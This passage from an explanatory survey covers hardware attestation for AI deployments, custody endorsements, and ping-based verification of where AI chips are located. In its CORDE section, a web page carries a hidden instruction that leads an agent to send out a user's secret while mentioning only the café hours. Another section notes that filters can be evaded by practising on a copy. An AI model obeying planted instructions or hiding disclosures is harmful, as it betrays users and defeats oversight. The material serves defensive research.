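The relay flaw, CVE-2026-33697, has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists only one affected product, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, but other products share the design. As of September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's AI system vulnerable. They compare the flaw's score with lower ones for other attacks on confidential computing and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. WireTap and TEE.fail have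 no score in that comparison, but only because the chip makers had ruled them out of scope, so a relying party that ranked its risks by published severity would miss both.

A relay only works if the server's temporary private key leaks. Sakurai argues that, leaving aside bugs in the workload and unknown flaws in the platform, such a leak requires a physical attack, so preventing physical attacks would also prevent relays. Sardar and colleagues say bad random numbers can also expose the key, and cite a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They do not claim that this fault has compromised any attested connection, but it makes Sakurai's assumption that a leak requires a physical attack look a little optimistic.

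Nobody in this debate defends the seven methods as they stand. Van Lare, whose company Anjuna sells an alternative, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026) that the fault lies in one way of binding attestation to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. The researchers' own remedy is consistent with that view. They propose performing attestation after the connection is established, when both ends share a secret that the evidence can cover. The draft standard's authors withdrew it in July 2026, and Privasys, another affected vendor, switched to post-connection attestation in September.

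*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair called TLSLatch that leaves existing applications unchanged. In TLS, the server already sends the client a fresh public value for each new connection. With TLSLatch, the server's hardware attests that this value came from inside the protected environment. The client holds back its data until it has checked that the attested value matches the one in its own connection, and drops the data if they differ.

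On a server with a Hygon processor, a Chinese make with its own TEE, this added 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds to a small request, depending on the client's operating system. It added 0.4% to 4.6% to the time for 64-megabyte transfers. Heavy traffic is a bigger problem because the server has to produce a new attestation report for every connection, and it levelled off at about 270 connections a second. A batch mode gets close to ordinary speed, but it is of little use to the hospital because the client sends its data up to several seconds before getting the confirmation.

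TLSLatch assumes that nobody can forge the evidence, so it doesn't protect against the physical attacks. Gu and colleagues also point out that an attacker can still succeed with a live machine that the client's policy accepts. The client has to know which machines belong to the provider it meant to reach.

### How an organisation vouches for a chip

Ordinary attestation evidence leaves that out. As Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), a user then cannot judge the risk of a physical attack. The main repair is the custody endorsement, in which an organisation signs for the machines it controls. Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, built TEE Anchor to do this for Intel, AMD and Arm processors. It relies on an identifier that is unique to each processor and that already appears in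 the evidence or in the chip maker's certificate. If O adopted it, the process would go like this:

1. O's administrator reads the identifier of each server's processor from data that the chip maker or the chip has signed, after checking that signature against the chip maker's root certificate.
2. O puts the identifier and the type of TEE into a certificate, signs it with a key that leads back to O's own root certificate, and publishes the result.
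3. When a server presents evidence, the verifier first carries out ordinary attestation. If that fails, it stops.
4. The verifier then checks O's certificate and compares the identifier in it with the one in the evidence. If they match, the server is one that O has vouched for.
5. If O sells a server, retires it or learns of a compromise, it adds the certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers that consult the list reject the machine.

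O certifies the identifier rather than the key that signs the evidence because each security update changes the key but not the identifier. O can also revoke a certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

In Sakurai's tests, step 4 added about 5.2 milliseconds to a check on TDX and 5.5 on SGX, and consulting the revocation list added less than 1 millisecond more. On TDX, the check took 36% longer than the ordinary check alone, though the delay was still small. Arm had no production hardware for its version, so Sakurai tested it on an emulator.

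TEE Anchor still works if an attacker extracts a key from a server that O never certified, such as one in a basement. The chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which O has not certified, so the comparison in step 4 fails. The design does not cover a key taken from a machine that O did certify. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its premises and purchasing. That is reasonable for a bank that wants to keep impostors out, but here it rules out O as an attacker, and O is the one party the relying party wanted to check.

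The certificate also contains no address, so O could ship a certified server to another country and every check would still pass. Where a machine is and who manages it are therefore separate questions, though Sakurai treats them as nearly the same. The part of O's claim about country C remains an assertion unless somebody measures the server's location, for example by timing signals.

### Other ways to vouch for a machine

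Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is the scheme most similar to TEE Anchor. The owner signs an identifier that Intel assigns to each platform, and the verifier matches that identifier against Intel's certificate. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and cancels its old endorsements, which helps after a key theft. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported that Intel had not yet released the tools. Sakurai found that Intel was shipping POE with its attestation software by September 2026.

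A cloud company registered with AMD can request a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) for a particular machine. The machine then signs its reports with that key instead of the chip's own, and AMD's certificate for the key names the cloud company. AMD takes part in the endorsement, but the cloud company designates the machine.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which Rezabek and colleagues proposed in a later paper, adds a second security component, a TPM on the same host as the TEE. The TEE's evidence attests to a key in the TPM, and the cloud provider certifies the TPM. This is meant to tie the evidence to the provider's hardware even when an attacker controls the hypervisor. It also makes the check slower and dependent on TPMs, which have had flaws of their own.

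Proof of Cloud is an alliance of several organisations that keeps a shared registry of chips and their physical locations. Its members have people witness that a given machine is under a given provider's control, and a majority must approve each entry. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only this tier, which relies on human witnesses, was working. Checking processors one at a time doesn't scale, and outsiders could not yet query the registry.

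| Scheme | Who vouches | What identifies the machine | TEEs covered | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own machines | Chip identifier | Intel, AMD, Arm | Nobody checks the organisation's premises |
| POE | The platform's owner | Intel's platform identifier | Intel only | The same |
| VLEK | AMD, at a cloud company's request | A signing key issued for that company | AMD only | Closed to most other organisations |
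| DCEA | The cloud provider | A certified TPM on the same host | Confidential virtual machines | About 300 ms for a virtual TPM's quote, 550 ms for a physical one's |
| Proof of Cloud | Several independent organisations | Chip identifier in a shared registry | Those whose chips the members have witnessed | Slow, and early in its development |

Sakurai presents it as an advantage of TEE Anchor over Proof of Cloud that each organisation decides for itself, without needing anyone else's vote. For a relying party that distrusts O, Proof of Cloud has the advantage, because it is the only one of the five in which someone other than the provider or its supplier has checked in person. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* describes another option that would involve an outsider, in which a certification body approves the site and sensors detect anyone opening the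 machines. The paper cites Apple as an example.

### Whether this brings back trust in the operator

A reader of *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* asked whether its argument was "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" (the cloud services of Google, Microsoft and Amazon). The author answered that the attacks show TEEs fail when an attacker has physical control of the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement shows the attacker doesn't have it. He conceded that relying on these endorsements concentrates trust in a few companies and doesn't protect against governments that can compel them.

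The answer works if the attacker and the custodian are different parties. Suppose O were a small company that rented its servers from a large cloud provider. O could not reach the hardware, and the provider would have little interest in whether O ran M or a cheaper model. The provider's endorsement would remove O's best way to produce a forgery, and the relying party could go back to roughly the 5% figure. A hospital could reasonably treat that as a large gain over O's word.

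In the running example, O owns the machines and endorses them itself, so the relying party still has to trust O, but about less than it would without attestation. Without attestation, it has to believe that nobody at O ever changed the model, switched off filter F or altered a configuration file. With attestation and an endorsement, it has to believe that nobody tampered with certain processors or took their keys, and that the TEE had no exploitable flaw. An engineer under pressure to cut costs could change the model, filter or configuration with a few keystrokes, whereas tampering with the processors or taking their keys requires equipment, planning and people who know that they are committing fraud.

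Physical custody is also easier to audit than software. An inspector can check seals, door records and camera footage, and a locked cage changes less often than a configuration, which might change ten times a day. Inspecting D would not rule out a spare server elsewhere, but an extracted key is useful to O only if its identifier is on O's list. The inspector can therefore ask to see every machine on the list and treat any that O cannot produce as suspect.

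The endorsement also helps with accountability, because it ties the chip identified in a quote to a company. If O has certified the chip, a quote forged with the chip's key can be traced to O. In the deterrence example, that raises the chance of proving who lied but not the chance of detecting the lie. A good forgery looks exactly like a genuine quote, so the first sign of one would probably come from an employee or an inspection.

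Some threats, such as secret government orders, are the same no matter who signs. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell and could receive such orders too. Using several operators in different countries helps with checking outputs, because if they all run the same work, a single honest operator is enough to show that another's output differs. But it makes the hospital's records harder to keep secret, because they could leak from any operator that holds them. Hardware that is secure even against whoever holds it would be a better answer, but the research projects working on it are years from a product.

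### The French and German agencies

ANSSI dated its paper 1 October 2025, the day after WireTap became public and four weeks before TEE.fail. It relied on a longer record, since researchers had regularly got around these protections for ten years. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing is not secure enough against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks". It advises customers who fear such attacks from their cloud provider to choose one they trust, or to run their own hardware under physical guard. It also finds that the technology does not by itself meet section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French government's requirements for cloud providers.

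ANSSI still tells customers to switch the protections on and judges them a net benefit in most cases. They make it harder for other tenants to exploit flaws in the server and for an administrator to read memory directly. This advice fits the case for custody endorsements fairly well. A customer should first find a custodian it can trust, and the hardware then limits the damage from individual employees and intruders. ANSSI would not accept the endorsement as a reason to trust a custodian that the customer otherwise suspects.

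Parts of the paper are already dated. It recommends that providers adopt open protocols for tying connections to attestation, such as RA-TLS, but *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on RA-TLS and one other design. The paper also criticizes the cloud services of the time for not letting customers attest every stage of startup, which is a separate problem that no custody endorsement would fix.

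Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has taken a narrower position. Its deputy spokesperson, Carina Hilt, told The Register, a technology news site, that confidential computing alone "cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty" and does not remove dependence on other services, such as identity and key management. Sardar and colleagues cite this as official support for their findings about TLS, but Hilt was talking about dependence on providers and mentioned no protocol flaw. Her point about keys still applies to O's customers. If O also runs the service that stores the keys to the hospital's records, O can read the records without attacking a processor. ANSSI's remedy is to have the customer or a separate company hold the keys and release them only after successful attestation, but a failure on either side then causes an outage.

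## Experiments that bind claims about model and safeguards to hardware

In most deployments, the hardware's measurements stop before the AI model loads, so even if nobody has attacked the hardware, a relying party has only O's claim that it is running model M and filter F. Researchers have built prototypes that extend these measurements to the model file, the safety filter, the data that leaves the machine and the results of an audit.

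### An agent's record tied to a machine's state

Sokolov started from a signed log of an AI agent's actions, which he calls an action evidence package. Each entry gives the action, the person or policy that authorised it, and the outcome. The outcome's hash and a fresh nonce go into a TPM quote, which ties the entry to the machine, and one of the quoted registers identifies the model. Sokolov tried four cases on a single workstation:

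| What he presented to the verifier | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A machine in its approved state, with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| The same machine with a different value in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid, but the registers don't match the reference values |
| The quote from the first case, replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome alongside the genuine quote from the first case | Rejected |

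The second case matters most for O's claim. Sokolov gives separate verdicts on authorisation and on the platform, so a reviewer could see "Authorised, Contested". This would mean the log was in order even though the machine was not in the state the operator claimed.

The experiment tested only the protocol, because the TPM was a software emulator, which cannot protect its keys from the computer's owner as a separate chip can. Sokolov also never hashed a model. The register held a labelled placeholder, and he simulated a swapped model by using a different placeholder. The agent's log was synthetic, and the verifier was a simple substitute that did not check any chip maker's certificates. The replay was the only kind of staleness he tested, and his verdicts rest on a provisional mapping to draft standards. He calls the result a feasibility demonstration and does not report overhead.

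The signed quote ties a particular outcome to a particular machine state, but even on real hardware, a reviewer could not independently confirm that outcome by rerunning M on the same input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the answer may differ. Sokolov notes that recording the random number generator's state would help only if the reviewer could also reproduce the arithmetic exactly, which is difficult on parallel hardware.

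### Hashing the real model

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured real models on a server with Intel's TDX and an Nvidia H100 accelerator. Their software runs in a protected virtual machine. It hashes the model, the user's query, the response and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model. It then puts these hashes and evidence from the accelerator into a TDX quote.

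For a single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B, a 15-gigabyte model, this raised the total time from 14.5 seconds to 43.3. Nearly all the extra time went into hashing the model file, which the software did only once per session. In a session of 50 prompts, the total rose from 227 seconds to 256. Measurement accounted for 11% of that total, and for 4% and 6% with two smaller models. Producing the signed evidence took about a second. An operator that kept M loaded for days could probably spread the measurement time over many more prompts.

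The same system can attest training. For GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, it added 5.6% to training time when the software read the data from disk in random order, and almost nothing when the data fitted in memory. The quote also covers the virtual machine's image. If that image includes the training code, the quote could help expose a backdoor of the kind Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa described. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines, which any large model needs, to future work.

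They also used Tamarin, a tool that searches for attacks on an abstract version of a protocol, to confirm that the protocol's guarantees hold under their threat model. In that model, the attacker controls the host's software and disks but cannot use side channels or physical attacks, even though O owns the servers. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses the same kinds of hardware for a regulatory sandbox that checks each of an agent's actions against a policy before allowing it. The overhead is under 1%, and the threat model also excludes physical attacks.

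### Proof that a filter ran

A hash of the filter F would not show that F was on, because O could load F and then route answers around it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting the filter in a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The wrapper's code is public, and the hardware measures it before the developer loads the private agent, so a user can check the filter without seeing the agent. For each response, the hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the request and the response.

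The researchers ran this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the open-source agent OpenClaw. They altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification caught every change. Filtering and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer than outside the enclave, and each attestation added about 100 milliseconds. The rented machine cost only $0.19 an hour, but that was 18.5 times the price of a typical one for this agent, because an enclave has to keep its whole system in memory.

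Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety. The content filter they used, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged was safe, so a relying party could be certain that the filter had run on every message and still expect it to miss nearly half of the unsafe ones. Since the filter is public, a malicious developer can also practise on a copy until harmful answers get through. The hardware doesn't measure the private agent, so if the wrapper has a flaw, the agent might run commands inside the enclave and bypass the filter. The researchers suggest restricting what the developer can load to prompts and other text that cannot run as code.

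The tested setup had a further gap because Llama Guard, the filter's model, and GPT-5.1, the agent's model, ran on outside services that the enclave reached over the internet. The measurement therefore covered the code that called Llama Guard but not Llama Guard itself. An encrypted connection can show that a reply came from the genuine service, but the user still has to trust the service to run the model it names. If O built its system this way, M and the most important part of F would remain asserted.

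### A record of what leaves the machine

The hospital also cares where its records go after M reads them. An AI agent that searches the web or calls other services may send out parts of a patient's record, and proof that M and F ran would not reveal this. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a system built around the rule "confine or declare". Data derived from a user's input stays in the protected machine unless the software first records its exact contents, its recipient and a stated reason in a log that the user can read.

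The agent and the log run in separate protected environments. A disclosure goes like this:

1. The agent's software sends the record to the log.
2. The log stores the record under the next number in that user's sequence and confirms that it has done so.
3. The software sends the data, and only to the recipient in the record.
4. When the user later asks for all the records, the log signs the latest number along with the user's nonce. The user can then see whether any record is missing.

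The provider could still try to keep one log for the agent and show the user another. CORDE prevents this by giving each log its own key pair. Before sending any data, the user checks that the agent's software is using the log with the expected public key.

In a demonstration with invented data, a user told the agent a secret and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent the secret, but its answer to the user mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the user could find the secret in the log.

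The researchers tested CORDE on AMD processors with an H100, using 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents make many calls to outside services. With declarations, the average task took 0.44% longer. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched a record in the log. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, both with and without CORDE. When the researchers made the log fail, the software did not send the data.

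Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will avoid anything a user could later detect. They don't cover secrets hidden in innocent-looking text, leaks through timing, or what recipients do with the data afterwards. They don't guarantee that the log stays available, and they trust the hardware to keep the provider out. The provider's stated reason for a disclosure is also unverified.

Within those limits, CORDE addresses omission, which a valid quote from one server does not. It gives the user evidence that the list of disclosures is complete and that each entry is accurate, because all of the user's data has to leave through software that the hardware has measured. A regulator counting O's servers has no comparable single exit point to monitor.

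### Audit results tied to a model

The hospital may know the hash of the model that answered it, but it still relies on O's assertion that the auditor examined that model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol to let users check this. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, so the auditor never sees the model and the owner never sees the test questions. The TEE runs the test and signs the result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The parties publish the signed record in a log. When a user later sends a prompt, the TEE checks that the loaded model has the audited hash and returns evidence linking the model, its test result, the prompt and the response.

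The prototype ran three benchmarks on Nitro Enclaves with a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to four bits per weight. These enclaves could not use an accelerator, so the prototype produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor. The paper's figure of 21.7 is the cost ratio of the ordinary cores to the graphics processor.

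Newer hardware has removed much of this overhead. Chantasantitam and colleagues also attested benchmark runs, and on the H100 their measurements added at most about 11% to the running time on an already protected machine.

The compression is a more awkward problem. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues can prove that one file is a compressed version of the other, but if O serves the full model, its users have a test result for a different file. The protocol also requires trust in the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues say that memory encryption keeps out physical attackers, but their paper appeared before the attacks of autumn 2025.

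*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a similar method for any secret code or model and assumes that the developer may be dishonest. A TEE audits the secret file and signs the verdict together with the file's hash. The relying party later compares that hash with the one in the running machine's evidence. So far Imamura has only run a security scanner on Python code inside Intel's SGX, which is a long way from auditing a large model.

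His warnings apply to both designs. A developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so he advises relying parties to specify in advance which audit they require. Because of the physical attacks, he also wants a neutral third party to host the machine. A regulator who wanted an attested audit of M should therefore be the one to choose the test, and should make sure the test runs outside data centre D.

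### What a receipt leaves open

O's customers would find such evidence easier to use if every operator supplied it in the same format. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, July 2026) proposes one. After each request, the software in the TEE signs a receipt containing hashes of the model, the request, the response and the platform's attestation document, along with the hardware's measurements, the time and some operating data. The hardware's signature covers the public key for these receipts, so a verifier can check that the key belongs to a measured workload.

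The draft is unusually frank about what a valid receipt does not establish:

- The hash identifies a set of model files, but it does not by itself show that the software loaded or ran them.
- The request and response hashes do not prove that the response is what the model produced from that request.
- The attestation document usually dates from when the software started, and the receipt's timestamp comes from the software, so neither proves when the model ran.
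- A set of receipts may be incomplete, because a log cannot reveal a receipt that nobody submitted.
- The receipt covers the main processor but not the accelerator, where most of the AI computation happens.
- A model with the correct hash may still give harmful or wrong answers.

A verifier can close the first two gaps by inspecting the measured software to confirm that it hashes what it actually loads and processes. The receipt then depends on that inspection as much as on the hardware.

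Tsyrulnikov also sorts the receipt's fields by how a reader could check them. Most are self-asserted, including the time, the model's name and version, and the receipt's sequence number. Readers can check the model, request and response hashes if they have the originals or a trusted reference. The hardware measurements count as evidence only after a verifier has compared them with the attestation document.

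One self-asserted field gives the system's mode as "production" or "evaluation". The draft forbids verifiers from treating "production" as a good sign, because a dishonest system would also report it. According to the draft, the working group dropped a similar field from an earlier standard because a device's statement about its own security proves nothing.

The list of fields is closed, and none of them is for a location, so O could put M's hash in a receipt of this kind but not country C.

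### From a format to a guarantee

The developer that licensed M to O could go further and withhold the model until the hardware passes a check. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the model's weights stay encrypted and a service called a key broker holds the key. The broker sends the key only if the protected workload passes an ordinary attestation, and it encrypts the key so that only that workload can use it.

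This could let the developer count launches, which O's quotes alone do not allow, because every launch would need a key. It works only if O has never had an unencrypted copy of M.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker because it runs the broker and the workload as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 checks in the accompanying test suite use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the accelerator. Passing them all would show that the code follows the specification but would provide no evidence about O's servers.

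Pogorelec notes that even a test on the real servers would not reveal whether someone had extracted a chip's key. If O had such a key, the broker could send O the means to decrypt M. Withdrawing access later would not remove any copy O had already made.

A signed format can also omit hardware evidence. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that lets an organisation use a model only after checking signed statements about how it was trained and scanned. The paper plans experiments but reports none. Such a gate could show who vouched for M's file when it arrived, but O could pass the file through the gate and then run something else.

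### Which parts of O's claim become measured

Applied to O's statement, the experiments give this result:

| Part of the claim | What the prototypes can measure | What O or somebody else still asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | The hash of the file used for a given answer, and that file's score on a chosen test | That M behaves well outside the test |
| Filter F on | That a given answer passed through the filter's code | That the filter catches what O promises, and which model it uses if that runs elsewhere |
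| The given week | The machine's state for each answer that comes with fresh evidence | What happened with all other answers |
| Data centre D | Nothing new | That the machine is in D |
| Country C | Nothing | The location |

The experiments give the most support to the claim about M. Chantasantitam and colleagues showed that commercial hardware can measure a real model with modest overhead, so the earlier assumption that O's deployment measures M's file now depends on whether O chooses to do so. The claim about F is only partly supported, because the hardware can show that the filter ran but not that it works.

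The hospital gains more from this than the regulator does. If the hospital accepts only answers that come with fresh evidence, the gaps between one nonce and the next no longer affect it, and CORDE would also show it where its data went. The regulator wants to know about everything O ran that week, which evidence for individual answers cannot establish.

The tests also involved less determined cheating than O might attempt. Sokolov, Jin and Shiina and their colleagues altered code, messages and records, or made parts of the system fail, but none of them tried to extract a key from a processor. Their results support a low chance of forgery by an operator that tampers only with software. The 5% figure still depends on who controls the hardware.

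None of this evidence bears on country C, so the 0.918 ceiling on confidence in O's whole sentence still stands.

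## Measuring where chips are

An ordinary quote does not support O's claim that its servers are in country C. A relying party can test that claim separately by timing how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place, because no signal travels faster than light. Most research on this method comes from efforts to stop smugglers from taking American AI chips to China. Smuggling is a demanding test case because smugglers have a strong incentive to evade the check.

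### Chip smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October 2026, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of these chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows the true number, because prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes and researchers have to estimate how many they missed.

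Chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, says that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. C4ADS (2026) lists purchases by universities as another route.

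Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. A signed promise from the buyer would not help much, because a company that plans to disappear has no penalty to fear.

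The chip maker's word has not been a good substitute for measurement. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), which compares the two statements, argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips went. If so, Huang's first statement could have been sincere and still of little use to a regulator.

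### How a timed reply limits distance

Ping-based location verification relies on a chip's ability to prove its identity with a built-in key. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining it with a central registry of chips. The full process would go like this:

1. The registry records the chip's identifier and the place where its owner is supposed to keep it.
2. A landmark server, which stands at a known place and which the verifier trusts, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
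3. The chip signs the nonce with its own key and sends it back.
4. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.
6. If the overlap lies inside the permitted country, the chip passes. If it doesn't, somebody investigates.

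The calculation in step 4 is

$$\text{distance} \le \frac{\text{signal speed} \times (\text{round-trip time} - \text{processing time})}{2}$$

Suppose the round trip takes 2 milliseconds (ms) and the processing time is negligible. The signal then travels for 1 ms each way. Light covers 300 km in that time, so the chip is within 300 km of the landmark. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which gives a limit of about 200 km. The smaller limit narrows the location more, but it assumes that O has no faster connection, such as a radio link, whose signals travel through air at nearly the full speed of light. A verifier that suspects O of cheating should therefore use 300 km.

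The verifier must also avoid subtracting too much processing time. If it subtracts 1 ms for signing, but O's chip can sign in 0.2 ms, O has 0.8 ms to spare and could keep the chip 120 km beyond the calculated limit. A cautious verifier subtracts only the shortest time in which the chip could sign.

O or a congested network can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply. Each extra millisecond can add as much as 150 km to the circle's radius. O can't make the chip look nearer, because the chip can't sign a nonce before receiving it and nobody can guess the nonce in advance. O could put a decoy computer next to the landmark, but without the chip's key, the decoy would have to forward the nonce to the real chip and wait for the answer, which takes at least as long as a direct exchange.

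A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network was busy. How well a fast reply identifies the country depends on how far the landmark is from the border. If a chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 5 ms, it is within 750 km, and the nearest part of mainland China or Hainan is more than twice that far away. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that answers a landmark there in 2 ms could be in either Vietnam or China.

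### What the distance does not show

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things a regulator may want to know: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. A ping addresses only the first. A chip in Malaysia could pass every location check while a company in Shanghai rents it over the internet to train a model. BIS issued rules on remote access in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, describes them as an attempt to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get around export limits.

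A ping also can't find a chip that doesn't answer. Someone who has smuggled a chip to China can block the landmark's messages. The regulator then knows that the chip has missed a check, but a chip that is broken, switched off or in a data centre with no internet connection would miss it too. If 100,000 chips were where they should be and ordinary faults made 1% of them miss a check, investigators would have 1,000 false leads.

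The method fails if someone copies the chip's key, because the decoy next to the landmark can then sign the nonce itself while the real chip runs in another country. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that adversaries with physical access could extract these keys, and a chip smuggler has that access. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests, but picking one chip out of hundreds of thousands is much harder.

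Stealing keys is more of a burden for a large smuggler than for O. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes to extract a key from an Intel processor. If an AI chip took as long, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need 2,500 hours of careful work, while an operator with 41 chips would need about ten hours.

The relying party's confidence in O's sentence was 0.913 when the software was attested but O only asserted the location. Suppose a ping is as reliable as attestation that is hard to forge, so that a chip inside C passes 98% of the time and a chip outside C passes 5% of the time. Confidence in the country then rises to 0.994, and confidence that M ran in C with F on rises to about 0.99. If O can fake both kinds of evidence 60% of the time, confidence in the whole sentence is only 0.877, compared with 0.860 when O only asserts the country. The risks of forged attestation and forged pings are likely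 to rise together, because an operator that can extract keys can forge both.

This calculation requires the ping and the quote to come from the same machine. Otherwise O could run M in one country and answer pings from a machine in another. The calculation also supports only the claim about country C, because a ping is too imprecise to distinguish data centre D from its neighbours. To confirm the exact site, the relying party still needs an inspection or a custody endorsement it trusts.

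### Tests on real chips and their cost

Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, they used ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks, which suggests that a regulator might not have to build its own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report in which two sources said that Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses something similar to track its own AI chips around its data centres to protect against theft. A company tracking its own chips has no reason to falsify their location, so this is evidence that tracking is practical, but not that it can withstand a dishonest owner.

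IAPS researchers estimate that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. They expect a worldwide network to need between 100 and 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is small compared with the $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips that reached China secretly in three months, according to a *Financial Times* investigation cited by Transformer. The server estimate leaves out the investigators needed to follow up failed checks, who may well cost more than the servers.

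### CSET's comparison of methods

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most thorough assessment so far of ways to locate a chip. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips* judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

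They looked at inspections in person, by mail and by video, at inventory management software, and at three kinds of geolocation. GPS uses satellites, topology-based methods use the networks a chip connects to, and pings measure delay. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. GPS is far more precise than a ping, but as Transformer notes, its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls, and they are easy to fake.

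To choose between the two remaining methods, the authors modelled what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. Pings also scale better, presumably because a landmark can check thousands of chips while an inspector has to travel to each site. CSET still wants inspectors to investigate the leads that pings produce. An inspector can also see whether a chip is really there, which matters if someone may have copied its key.

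The report cautiously predicts that pings would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a cost it calls "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise said the extra expense could deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much. The report also argues that the method's serious limitations have had too little attention. One is accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light covers 20 miles and back in about 0.2 ms, so even a slight delay in the network equipment can make the result less accurate. Twenty miles is usually enough to identify a country, but not to distinguish between nearby data centres.

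CSET recommends that BIS first let companies choose among methods that meet the criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require a particular one. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting any that are elsewhere, even after several changes of owner. This would help with smugglers' long resale chains, in which each seller can say that the chip was the next buyer's responsibility.

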